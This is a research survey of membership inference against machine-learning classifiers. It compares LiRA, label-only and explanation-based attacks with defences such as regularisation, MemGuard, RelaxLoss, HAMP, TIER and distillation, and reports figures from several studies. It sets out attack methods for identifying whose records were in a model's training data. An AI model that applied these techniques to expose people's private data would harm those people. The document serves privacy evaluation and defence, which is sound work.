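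Label smoothing produced the strangest result in both studies. On CIFAR-100, smoothing with α = 0.5 raised test accuracy in Kaya and colleagues' experiments from 57.3% to about 60.7% and reduced the threshold attack's advantage by 32%. But the accuracy of the trained attack model rose from 75% to about 90%.

Kaya and colleagues hypothesise that the network overfits the smoothed labels themselves. In the ten-class example with α = 0.1, the network may learn to output almost exactly 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for every other class when given a training picture of a cat. For a new cat it may also output 0.91, but with 0.05 for "dog" and about 0.005 for each remaining class. An attacker who looks only at the probability of the correct class cannot tell the two pictures apart, but an attack model given all the probabilities can learn that an even spread over the wrong classes suggests membership.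 This hypothesis fits the difference between the two attacks' results.

Mild weight decay sometimes made membership inference more effective. On CIFAR-10, the weight decay setting that gave the best accuracy increased the trained attack's advantage by 36%. In the later LiRA experiments, raising weight decay from a tenth of its usual value to the usual value increased the true-positive rate from 4.8% to 5.9% and improved test accuracy.

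Adversarial training, which defends a network against inputs altered to cause errors, can raise the risk of membership inference. It trains the network on versions of each record altered in this way, so the network has to fit a small region around every training record. On difficult data, the network usually fits the regions around training records much better than those around new records. An attacker can use this difference by altering a record slightly and checking how much the network's answer worsens.

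A method can also defeat the known attacks while members remain distinguishable in some other way. Kaya and colleagues tested for this with a white-box measure. They took records on which a network had a fairly high loss and changed the pixels in small steps until the loss fell below the median for training records. Members usually needed smaller changes. Training with random noise added to the images cut the threshold attack's advantage on Fashion-MNIST to about 1%, yet the average change needed was still 12% smaller for members than for non-members. They suspect that noise moves the regions where the network is confident without preventing overfitting. Distillation left similar gaps, while for dropout and random cropping the measure agreed better with the attack results. Kaya and colleagues did not turn the measure into an attack, so the gaps are a reason for caution about these methods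 but do not prove that they fail.

### LiRA against well-regularised networks

Jebreel and colleagues tested LiRA against the kind of model a careful engineer would deploy. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs) and Purchase-100 (about 197,000 shopping records). For each training recipe they trained 256 shadow models, and each record was in the training sets of 128 of them. They used each model as the target once and averaged the results.

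The baseline repeated the original LiRA training recipe. The second recipe combined stronger augmentation, dropout and heavier weight decay for the images, and 50% dropout with heavier weight decay for the shopping records. The third added transfer learning, in which the network first learned from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and then trained briefly on the sensitive data. The experiments did not include transfer learning for the shopping records, or combined regularisation without transfer learning for the traffic signs.

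| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Online LiRA: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, combined regularisation | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, combined regularisation | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, with transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.4% |
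| GTSRB, baseline | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.3% |
| GTSRB, with transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.1% |
| Purchase-100, baseline | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, combined regularisation | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, combined regularisation cut LiRA's success to about a quarter while test accuracy rose slightly. This contradicts the earlier finding that protection always reduces accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 and Purchase-100 combined regularisation did lower accuracy by one to two points. Transfer learning improved accuracy and reduced leakage. Part of its accuracy gain came from a newer network design, but when Jebreel and colleagues kept the design the same, pretraining still cut the true positive rate more than tenfold. The attack covered only the sensitive records from the second stage of training, so the results do not apply to the images used for pretraining.

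The attack figures make the defence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the table shows only one version of online LiRA and an attacker can choose whichever works better. The version shown estimates the spread of scores separately for each record, and it was the stronger one against the overfitted CIFAR-10 baseline. The other version uses one spread for all records. It did better against the regularised CIFAR-10 networks, with a TPR of 3.5%, or 0.8% after transfer learning.

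More tailored queries might help the attacker further. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* argues that when a model trains on altered copies of a record, the attacker should judge all the copies together, and reports that such attacks consistently outperform the original method. The 2026 tests used 18 versions of each image, made by flips and small shifts, but did not include the rotations, colour changes or CutMix patches used in the regularised training. Jebreel and colleagues note that the benefit of extra copies fades once a network stops overfitting, but they did not test copies matched to the regularised training.

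They also propose the loss ratio as a warning sign that engineers can compute without training shadow models. Over 41 configurations, LiRA's success rose with the ratio, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. The relationship is weaker across datasets. The Purchase-100 baseline had a ratio of 1.70 and a TPR of 4.5%, while the regularised CIFAR-10 networks had higher ratios and lower TPRs.

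### How far to trust an accusation

An attack's accusations become less reliable as members become rarer. Its precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of its accusations that are correct:

PPV = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The prior, π, is the share of candidates who are members. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members and wrongly flags 0.01% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, 99% of its accusations are correct. At a prior of 10% the figure is 92%, and at 1% it is 50%.

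The formula also depends on the false-positive rate the attacker actually gets, which is hard to control from outside. Most evaluations set LiRA's threshold using the target model's scores on records whose membership the evaluator knows. Jebreel and colleagues instead computed a threshold for each of the other 255 shadow models and gave the attacker the median. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Each CIFAR-10 model has about 25,000 non-members, so that rate allows only 0.25 false positives. A threshold fitted to the target model therefore produces none, and its precision is 100% by construction. With the shadow-model threshold, the precision on CIFAR-10 was as follows.

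| Training | Separate spread for each record: π = 10% | π = 1% | One spread for all records: π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 93% |
| Combined regularisation | 91% | 67% | 97% | 80% |
| With transfer learning | 71% | 49% | 84% | 59% |

Regularisation brings the IN and OUT scores closer together, so a threshold that suits one network suits another less well. For the regularised CIFAR-10 networks, the first version of LiRA had an average false-positive rate of 0.033%, more than thirty times the target, because the threshold was badly wrong for some networks. The second version kept its rate near 0.002%, and at a prior of 1%, four in five of the records it identified as members were correct. A looser threshold finds more members but makes each identification less reliable. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1% and a prior of 1%, the first version's precision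 was 22% with combined regularisation and 5% with transfer learning.

Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times, changing only the random seed, to measure how much the flagged records change between runs. At the stricter threshold, about half of the images flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Only 367 of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run were flagged in all twelve. Small changes to the training recipe or the network design reduced this overlap further.

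LiRA ranked the images more consistently. On average, 330 of the 500 images that one run rated most exposed were also in another run's top 500, and most of the rest were only a little further down its list. An engineer looking for records to protect should therefore use a longer list or combine several runs.

### Averages and the most exposed record

Jebreel and colleagues argue that these conditions are closer to real use than those of earlier tests, because hospitals and banks want accurate models and so have good reason to regularise them. The models most open to attack are therefore also the least suitable for deployment. Training the attack's shadow models also takes a lot of compute. One CIFAR-10 network took them about seven minutes to train, and all 256 took about 29 hours. They accept that scarce or unbalanced data, a shift in the data over time or white-box access could make the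 models leak again, and that they tested only small and medium-sized classifiers. Within those limits, they suggest that differential privacy may be unnecessary when a model generalises well enough.

That suggestion goes further than their evidence. Their TPR and precision figures are averages over a whole dataset, and they planted no canaries. On undefended networks, the average TPR was 4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the TPR for the most exposed image was 99.9%. A fall in the average from 10.3% to 0.5% therefore does not establish how well the most exposed person is protected. Strong regularisation might help that person too. The regularised CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 1.2% of their own training images, against 0.06% for the baseline, and some of those images may be the odd ones that a baseline network memorises. Only a test on canaries or on individual records could show whether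 that person is protected.

Jebreel and colleagues also used the repeated runs to study individual images. For each image, they counted how many of the 128 models trained on it led LiRA to flag it, and they kept only images that LiRA never flagged for the 128 models trained without them. Across the twelve runs, 401 of these images had a count of 64 or more in at least one run. For those images, the attack succeeded at least half the time with no false alarms, although its average TPR at that threshold was only about 0.25%. No image reached that level in all twelve runs. Because the list changes between runs, it is hard to name the exposed records in advance, but, as Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge, this does not remove the risk from a particular model once it is deployed.

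## Did training methods built to hide training records survive adaptive attacks?

Ordinary regularisers protect training records only as a side effect of making a model generalise better. From 2018, researchers designed defences specifically against membership inference, and the first of these reduced the reported accuracy of attacks to almost exactly 50%, the level of guessing. Other groups achieved higher accuracy against the same defences by using knowledge of how they worked.

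### Training against a built-in attacker

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, put the attacker inside the training process. Their method trains a classifier f together with an attack model h, which receives a record, its label and the classifier's output, and estimates the probability that the record is a member. The objective is

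min_f ( L_D(f) + λ · max_h G(h) )

Here L_D(f) is the classifier's average loss on the training set D, and λ sets the weight of privacy against accuracy. G(h) measures how well the attack model separates D from a reference set D′, which holds other records from the same source:

G(h) = ½ · (average of log h over D) + ½ · (average of log(1 − h) over D′)

A perfect attack model outputs 1 for every member and 0 for every reference record, which gives the maximum, G = 0. One that always outputs 0.5 gets −0.69. Training alternates between the two networks. The attack model takes several steps to raise G, using equal batches from D and D′, and then the classifier takes one step to lower both its loss and the attack model's confidence that the batch came from the training set. The classifier doesn't learn to classify from the reference set, so the defence leaves less data for training it. For the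 shopping records of Purchase100, Nasr and colleagues set aside 20,000 reference records alongside 20,000 training records.

"Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization" borrows a proof from work on generative adversarial networks, which also train two networks against each other, to argue that training converges on a classifier whose outputs follow the same distribution for members and non-members. The best attack could then only guess, so the paper claims that the method guarantees membership privacy. The proof assumes that the networks have enough capacity and that training reaches the optimum. It also considers an attacker who compares an output with those of members and non-members in general, whereas LiRA compares each record's score with shadow-model scores for that same record. Single records can still stand out when the two groups match overall.

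In their tests, attack accuracy fell from 67.6% to 51.6% on Purchase100 and from 63% to 51% on Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records. The networks' test accuracy fell by about four points on each dataset. But the same results imply a larger leak, because the defended Purchase100 network correctly classified 92.2% of its training records and only 76.5% of the test records. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the network classifies a record correctly would therefore be right 57.9% of the time. For one of the CIFAR-100 networks, the same rule would be right 61.4% of the time, while the reported attack accuracy was 50.7%.

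Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Nasr and colleagues averaged the probability that the attack model assigned to the right answer, instead of counting right answers. An attack model that outputs 0.51 for every member and 0.49 for every non-member would separate them perfectly but score only 51%.

### The comparison with early stopping

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) replaced the trained attack model with simple statistics of the classifier's output. The attacks used the correctness rule, a threshold on the confidence in the correct class, and a threshold on the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. Song and Mittal set a separate threshold for each class, using shadow models trained with the same defence as the target.

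Entropy has the drawback that it ignores the correct label, so a confident mistake looks the same as a confident right answer. They therefore introduced a modified entropy, in which p_y is the probability of the correct class y:

M = −(1 − p_y) · log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i · log(1 − p_i)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes, the ordinary entropy of its output is 0.80 whichever class is correct. The modified entropy, M, is 0.16 if the correct class has probability 0.7 and 2.14 if it has probability 0.2. A low M is therefore a more reliable sign than low ordinary entropy that the record was in the training data.

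They also compared each defended network with an undefended one whose training they had stopped at about the same test accuracy.

| Dataset and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correctness rule | Best simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, no defence | 99.8% | 80.9% | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Purchase100, adversarial regularisation | 92.7% | 76.6% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| Purchase100, early stopping | 92.9% | 76.4% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
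| Texas100, no defence | 81.0% | 52.3% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Texas100, adversarial regularisation | 56.6% | 46.4% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
| Texas100, early stopping | 59.3% | 47.9% | 55.7% | 59.5% |

Adversarial regularisation reduced membership leakage, but early stopping reduced it by about as much. On Texas100, the early-stopped network leaked slightly more and was 1.5 points more accurate. Early stopping needs no reference set or second network, so these results give little reason to prefer adversarial regularisation. Nasr and colleagues had compared adversarial regularisation with weight decay, which gave similar protection only when test accuracy fell to 32.1%, and they had used their own attack model for that comparison too.

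On Purchase100, adversarial regularisation lowered the best attack's accuracy by 7.6 points but the correctness rule's by only 1.4. Most of the gain came from confidences that revealed less about membership, while the gap between training and test accuracy hardly narrowed. On Texas100, both attacks' accuracy fell by about nine points because the network fitted its training records much less closely.

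### MemGuard and the limits of hiding confidence

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) changes the probabilities that a service returns, without changing the trained model. The defender trains its own attack classifier, which estimates the probability of membership from an output. For each query, MemGuard searches for the smallest change to the output that brings this estimate to exactly 0.5. The changed numbers must still be valid probabilities. The top class must also stay the same, because Jia and colleagues consider even a 1% loss of accuracy unacceptable in some medical and financial uses. They expect a change that works against the defender's classifier to work against the attacker's too, just as adversarial examples transfer between networks.

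A budget ε limits the average distortion, so MemGuard alters an output only with a certain probability. Suppose the model's output is 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, for which g estimates a 90% chance that the record is a member, and the nearest output with a 50% estimate is 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The three probabilities change by 0.44 in total. If ε is 0.22, the service returns the altered output half the time, and g's average estimate falls from 90% to 70%.

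Jia and colleagues did consider an attacker who knows the defence. They rejected simply making g give the wrong answer, since an attacker could then reverse every guess. They also noted that fresh randomness for each query would let an attacker recover the true output by repeating the question, so MemGuard makes the random choice once per record. But only two of the six attack models in their evaluation made any allowance for the defence. One rounded the probabilities to one decimal place, and the other used adversarial training to withstand small changes. Song and Mittal point out that neither attacker knew the exact algorithm that generated the noise.

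Song and Mittal instead applied MemGuard to their shadow models and set thresholds on the altered outputs. Jia and colleagues had reported attack accuracies of 50.1% on Location30, a set of location check-ins, and 50.3% on Texas100. The new attacks reached 69.1% and 74.2%. On Texas100, no attack on the defended network beat the correctness rule, which scored 74.2% with or without MemGuard because the defence had not changed the predicted labels. The network classified nearly all of its training records correctly but only 51.8% of the test records. MemGuard removed only the roughly five points of attack accuracy that confidence scores had added.

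MemGuard is the clearest case of confidence masking because it leaves the model itself unchanged. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to services that return only the top few classes, round their probabilities or raise the softmax temperature, because the correctness rule works equally well against all of them. Their own defence deliberately lowers training accuracy towards held-out accuracy. Like adversarial regularisation, it penalises the difference between the output distributions on the two sets, but it measures that difference with a fixed statistical distance instead of an attack model. The penalty alone also lowered test accuracy, so they combined it with mix-up training, which blends pairs of records and their labels. They report a better trade-off between privacy and test accuracy than MemGuard's, with privacy measured by average attack accuracy.

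### What predicted labels give away

The correctness rule is good for detecting a leak but poor at identifying individual members. Against a model with 88% test accuracy, it labels 88% of non-members as members. An attacker who sees only predicted classes needs a graded score to identify members confidently.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that attackers who see only the predicted class can get around confidence masking. One way is to check whether that class stays the same under a fixed set of alterations to the record. This works because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records a model fits.

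Alternatively, the attacker can estimate the distance to the boundary with a decision-only search, as used to make adversarial examples. The search starts from an image that the model assigns to another class and moves towards the record for as long as the predicted class stays wrong. The remaining distance is the estimate, and a large one suggests membership. This takes many more queries than testing a fixed set of alterations. Either way, the attacker trains shadow models with the same defence to learn which scores are typical of members.

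Label-only attacks also help to distinguish defences that reduce memorisation from those that only mask the evidence of it in confidence scores. Reducing memorisation should weaken both label-only attacks and attacks that use confidence scores, while masking weakens only the attacks that use confidence scores. A failed label-only attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may have used too few alterations of the input, or poorly chosen ones.

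### RelaxLoss and HAMP

RelaxLoss (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) is designed to keep training records from reaching the very low losses that reveal their membership. If a training batch's average loss is above a chosen floor, training proceeds as usual. Otherwise, the method takes a modified gradient ascent step, which changes the parameters to raise the loss.

HAMP (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) smooths the labels during training and adds a loss term that rewards high entropy, so that the network learns to make less confident predictions. When the model is in use, HAMP replaces the probabilities for every query with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. For example, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 might become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

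Aerni and colleagues rebuilt both defences on CIFAR-10 and tuned them to maximise privacy while keeping test accuracy at or above 88%. They ran LiRA on 500 ordinary images, then on 500 mislabelled canaries, using a label-only attack for HAMP.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Ordinary images: LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Canaries: adapted attack, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
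| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |

The two defences appear equally good on ordinary images. Their test accuracy is lower than the undefended network's partly because that network was trained with data augmentation, which both original recipes omit.

RelaxLoss does not mask confidences, so Aerni and colleagues attacked it with LiRA unchanged. The loss floor they chose, 0.59, probably explains much of the difference between ordinary images and canaries. It corresponds to a probability of about 0.55 for the labelled class. Many ordinary unseen images also get a moderate loss, so a member near the floor does not look unusual. But if a photograph of a horse is labelled "ship", a network that never saw the wrong label might give "ship" a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6, while one that trained on it and fitted it as far as the floor would give 55%. LiRA can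 easily tell these apart. The floor also applies only to the average loss of a batch, so an individual record can still fall below it.

To attack HAMP, Aerni and colleagues queried the model on 18 flipped and shifted copies of each image and recorded whether it classified each copy correctly. A logistic regression trained on the shadow models turned the 18 results into a membership score. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 2.1% of ordinary members, and this attack identified almost three times as many. It also identified 28.5% of the canaries, more than ten percentage points above LiRA's result.

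They also ran LiRA on the network without the random outputs, to separate the two stages' effects. The training stage gave moderate protection on ordinary images, but most of the apparent resistance to LiRA came from the random outputs. On the canaries, LiRA found more than twice as many members from the network's real confidences as the label-only attack found from its labels, so more than 57% of canaries were identifiable. The random outputs do hide some membership information from an attacker limited to 18 simple alterations, but Aerni and colleagues suspect that more intensive label-only attacks could recover much of it, so HAMP's 28.5% is best read as a lower limit on the leak.

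### TIER and attacks that use explanations

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, such as a map of the pixels that mattered most. In 2024, Liu, Wu and others used these maps for membership inference by hiding the most important pixels step by step and recording how the model's confidence fell. Confidence tends to fall more steeply for members, whose predictions often depend on memorised details.

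Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, proposed a regulariser against this attack in July 2026. For each training image, the method computes which pixels most affect the prediction, then hides the top 5%, 10% and 20% of them. It adds two penalties to the usual loss:

L = L_CE + λ · (L_KL + β · L_var)

L_CE is the usual classification loss. L_KL measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the pixels disappear, and L_var measures how much the drop in confidence varies across a batch. The constants λ and β set the weights. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the explanation-guided attack fell from 79–87%, depending on the type of explanation, to 58–60%. Test accuracy fell from 48% to 42%. MemGuard left the attack's accuracy at 79–86%.

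The evaluation is closer to those of 2018 and 2019 than to the later re-tests. Sharma and colleagues ran neither LiRA nor a label-only attack, and they describe no shadow models trained with TIER. Their closest equivalent to an adaptive attack is an audit in which the defender trains a membership classifier on the defended network's own members and non-members. On CIFAR-100 this classifier was right 58% of the time. But the defended network classified 74% of its training images and 42% of its test images correctly, so the correctness rule would be right about 66% of the time. On the other four datasets, where the accuracy gap was 10 points or less, the rule would be right between 52.5% and 55% of the time, close to the reported attack accuracies.

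Another of their measurements suggests that the signal reversed instead of disappearing. Without the defence, hiding 10% of the pixels changed predictions more for members than for non-members. With TIER, members' predictions changed less than non-members'. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two groups, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, rose from 0.5 to 0.9. An attacker who trained shadow models with TIER could learn the reversed pattern.

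If that distance applied to single images, one threshold would identify members with 95% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the audit's 58%. The distance may describe averages over groups of images, or the audit classifier may have missed the pattern. Running an attack with shadow models trained under TIER and measuring its success at a low false-positive rate would help settle the question.

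## Does distillation hide the data the teacher was trained on?

The defences described so far train the deployed model directly on the private records and try to limit what it memorises. With distillation, the owner instead trains a teacher on the private records and keeps it secret, uses it to label a separate set of data, and releases only a student trained on those labels. The student never trains on the private records, so it seems to have no private records to memorise.

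*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes this intuition as a privacy barrier around the teacher. The idea is appealing partly because outsiders can't query the teacher, so the owner can train it with whatever method gives the best accuracy.

### What the student can leak

Distillation is a chain of steps. The private records D determine the teacher, the teacher produces answers on the student's training inputs, and those answers determine the student. If those inputs do not themselves depend on the private records, the data processing inequality from information theory applies:

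I(D; student) ≤ I(D; answers) ≤ I(D; teacher)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The formula holds because anyone who has the teacher could distil a student from it and attack that student, so the best attack on the student cannot do better than the best attack on the teacher.

The inequality sets only an upper limit, so a student could leak as much as its teacher or nothing at all. Jagielski and colleagues expected most of the private information to disappear when the student is trained just on the teacher's answers, but only experiments can show how much does.

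### Distillation for Membership Privacy

*Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduces Distillation for Membership Privacy (DMP), the main defence built on distillation alone. DMP needs unlabelled reference data from the same source as the private records but with no records in common. A bank with labels for only a few of its customer records, for example, could use the unlabelled ones as reference data.

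1. Train a teacher on the private records with no defence at all.
2. Run the teacher on the reference data and keep the inputs for which its answers have low entropy, meaning that it puts nearly all the probability on one class.
3. Train a student of the same design on the selected inputs, with the teacher's soft labels as targets.

The selection in step 2 is the new part. Take one private record, and let θ be a teacher trained with it and θ′ a teacher trained without it. The student can reveal the record only if the two teachers answer the reference inputs differently. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compare the probabilities of ending up with the same student in the two cases, and show that the logarithm of their ratio is at most proportional to

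Σ_x | KL(θ(x) ‖ s(x)) − KL(θ′(x) ‖ s(x)) |

The sum runs over the reference inputs x, s(x) is the student's answer, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The sum is zero if both teachers give the same answers.

An owner cannot retrain the teacher without each record in turn, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simplify the expression until only the entropy of the teacher's answers remains. Intuitively, a single training record has little influence on the teacher's answer to an easy input. An answer of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03, and a small change in the teacher would shift the second answer more. The simplification relies on an idealised model of training, a linear approximation and correlations seen in experiments, so it gives a sensible rule for choosing data but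 no privacy guarantee for any record.

They checked the rule on Purchase100 by sorting the reference records by entropy and training one student on each successive group of 10,000. Students trained on higher-entropy soft labels were more accurate but easier to attack, because the information that helps the student learn also reveals something about the teacher's records.

In the main tests, the attacker had the student's parameters and knew half of the private records. The table gives the accuracy of this white-box attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tuned adversarial regularisation to give roughly the same protection as DMP.

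| Dataset | No defence: test accuracy | No defence: attack accuracy | DMP: test accuracy | DMP: attack accuracy | Adversarial regularisation: test accuracy | Adversarial regularisation: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 76.0% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| Texas100 | 48.7% | 84.0% | 48.6% | 55.3% | 33.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100, large network | 65.5% | 82.3% | 65.3% | 54.7% | 33.9% | 54.2% |
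| CIFAR-10 | 67.5% | 77.9% | 65.0% | 51.3% | 53.4% | 51.9% |

DMP lowered test accuracy by at most 2.5 points here, while adversarial regularisation lowered it by 14 to 32 points. On CIFAR-10, DMP also outperformed DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise during training. At nearly the same attack accuracy, the DP-SGD network classified only 52.2% of the test images correctly.

The average protection appears to be real and not a form of confidence masking. On Purchase100, the student was 10.1 points more accurate on private records than on new ones, compared with 24 points for an undefended network. Guessing "member" only when the student is correct would therefore be right 55% of the time, and the white-box attack did no better.

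But Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's evaluation measured average accuracy, and each attack applied one learned rule or threshold to all records. Their only adaptive attack tried to exploit the selection of reference data by labelling a record "member" if it resembled a selected reference input. It did little better than guessing, and they left further adaptive attacks to future work. They did not train shadow teachers and distil them, which is the obvious next step for an attacker who knows the defence.

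### LiRA against distilled students

Jagielski and colleagues took that step with two versions of LiRA. In Transfer LiRA, the attacker trains shadow teachers with and without a record, fits bell curves to their scores as usual, then applies them to the student's score. The attacker doesn't distil any models, so the attack works only to the extent that the student's answers resemble the teacher's. In End-to-End LiRA, the attacker repeats the whole defence by distilling every shadow teacher into a shadow student, then fits the curves to the shadow students' scores. This requires the unlabelled data on which the real student trained.

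They ran the attacks on four datasets, and removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 so that the teacher's and student's images would not overlap.

| Dataset | Model | Teacher's training set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small image network | 30,000 images |
| WikiText103 | Small GPT-2-style language model | 500,000 text records |
| Purchase100 | Network with one hidden layer | 20,000 shopping records |
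| Texas100 | Network with one hidden layer | 20,000 hospital records |

The attacks used 100 shadow models for calibration and more than 1,000 target models. Because each record was in some targets' training sets and not in others, Jagielski and colleagues could compute the attack's accuracy for each record, first against the teachers and then against the students. Both the average accuracy and the TPR at low FPR fell after distillation. But for 5% of the records, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on Purchase100 and 4 on Texas100.

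Jagielski and colleagues report that these records varied widely in how exposed they had been to attacks on the teacher, so low initial exposure does not explain all of the small falls. It could explain some of them, since an attack that is right 53% of the time can lose only 3 points before it is no better than guessing. Taken literally, the same figures mean that the other 95% gained more than 8, 5 or 4 points of protection. Distillation therefore helps most people in the dataset, but an owner cannot promise any particular person that it will help them.

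Records more exposed in the teacher also tended to be more exposed in the student. Reducing leakage from the teacher should therefore reduce leakage from the student too. SELENA, a defence that distils from several teachers trained on different parts of the data, builds on a similar idea.

These tests assume a strong attacker who holds the target records before training the shadow models, as in the online version of LiRA. End-to-End LiRA also assumes that the attacker knows the student's training inputs. Jagielski and colleagues chose these conditions to measure the worst case, because earlier evaluations of distillation had used weaker attacks. Their attack clearly beat a simple score threshold like the one in the DMP evaluation. An outsider who has to guess the student's training data would probably do worse.

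Two later studies found leaks in distilled language models as well. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that none of the techniques it tested protected the teacher's private training data. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can reveal private records supplied to its teacher during distillation.

These attacks also matter for model extraction, because the attacker's substitute is a student of the service's model. The attacker can use the substitute to test whether a record was in that model's training data without sending the record to the service.

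### How a parrot leaks through pictures of other things

If the student never trains on a private record, information about the record can reach it only through the teacher's answers on other inputs. To test this route directly, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that uses only those answers. The attacker does not query any model on the record itself or on altered copies of it.

For each private record j and each student input i, the attacker trains shadow teachers with and without j and fits two bell curves to the raw scores that they give i. The attacker then multiplies the likelihood ratios over the student inputs:

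Λ_j = Π_i p_in(j, i) / p_out(j, i)

p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at the real teacher's score for input i. A large Λ_j suggests that record j was in the private training set.

In this plain form, the attack did no better than guessing, but two changes made it work. First, for a private picture of a bird, the attacker uses the "bird" score of every student image, whatever that image shows, because the private record mostly affects the score of its own class. Second, the attacker keeps only the ten student images whose average scores differ most between the two sets of shadow teachers, since most of the others add only noise. With both changes, the attack on CIFAR-10 reached a TPR of 0.1% at an FPR of 0.01%, ten times the rate of guessing.

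The attack did far better on some records. It determined whether a red parrot labelled "bird" was in the training set with 73% accuracy, using the teacher's soft labels for ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds. The rest were from other classes but had similar red hues, and a teacher trained on the parrot gives such images a slightly higher probability of being birds. For a yellow car the attack reached 78%, and most of the useful images were other cars.

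Soft labels can reveal training data even if each one reveals little. Suppose that including the parrot in the teacher's training data raises the "bird" score of a red car by 0.4 standard deviations. An attacker who used that one score to guess whether the parrot was included would be right about 58% of the time. With ten independent scores, each shifted by the same amount, the attacker would be right about 74% of the time. Someone inspecting the soft labels one by one would see nothing unusual.

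The soft labels carry information about data the student never saw, in this case a single image of a parrot, as they did in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. Filtering out reference inputs that resemble private records would not have removed the red cars, because they resemble the parrot only in colour.

The indirect attack was weaker than End-to-End LiRA, although the student contains no more information about the private records than the soft labels do. The data processing inequality implies that the best possible attack on the soft labels is at least as strong as any attack on the student, so the indirect attack was evidently not the best one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training the student makes the information easier to find, because the student interpolates between its training inputs. The indirect attack also needs thousands of shadow models to work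 well. Jagielski and colleagues say it is generally impractical and present it mainly as an explanation of how the leak happens.

### What makes the leak larger or smaller

When Jagielski and colleagues put the near-duplicates back into CIFAR-10, the indirect attack worked much better on private images that had a near-duplicate in the student's training set. The teacher gives a near-duplicate almost the same soft label as the private image. Removing duplicates is a simple precaution that doesn't reduce accuracy, and in this case it raised the student's accuracy from about 87.5% to 88%.

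An attacker who can add data to the teacher's training set can also make other people's records easier to detect. Jagielski and colleagues used a known poisoning method that adds records with flipped labels. The poisoned teachers leaked more, and the leak through their soft labels increased correspondingly. Distillation neither blocked nor amplified the effect of the poisoning. They also note that an attacker who could add copies of a target record to the student's data would increase the risk for that record.

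#### Temperature

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argued that a higher temperature removes membership information from the teacher's answers. They tested this with a small CIFAR-100 network whose accuracy was 36.8% without a defence. As the temperature rose from 2 to 8, the attack's accuracy on the student fell from 57.4% to 51.7%. But the student's test accuracy also fell, from 37.3% to 12.3%, and a student that has learned almost nothing can leak little membership information.

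Jagielski and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the temperature from 0.1 to 4 on CIFAR-10. The student's accuracy stayed about the same across this range, but End-to-End LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about four times higher at a temperature of 4 than at 0.1. They attribute this to low temperatures pushing the soft labels towards hard labels, which carry less information about the teacher.

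They suspect that the loss of accuracy at high temperatures produced the earlier result. This explanation fits the figures at a temperature of 8 better than those between temperatures of 2 and 4, where test accuracy fell by only 1.6 points and attack accuracy by 1.8. The earlier attacks were also weaker, which may explain some of the difference. A high temperature is a poor defence against an attacker who obtains the soft labels, because they can multiply the scores by the temperature to recover the originals. Jagielski and colleagues know of no way to undo the effect of a low temperature on the student, but they leave open whether an adaptive attack could.

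#### Data from another source

An owner of sensitive records may not have similar data that is free to use for distillation. Jagielski and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher with images from CIFAR-100, which has no classes in common with CIFAR-10. The membership inference attack improved, although they had expected less similar data to reduce the leak, and the student's accuracy fell from 88% to about 85%.

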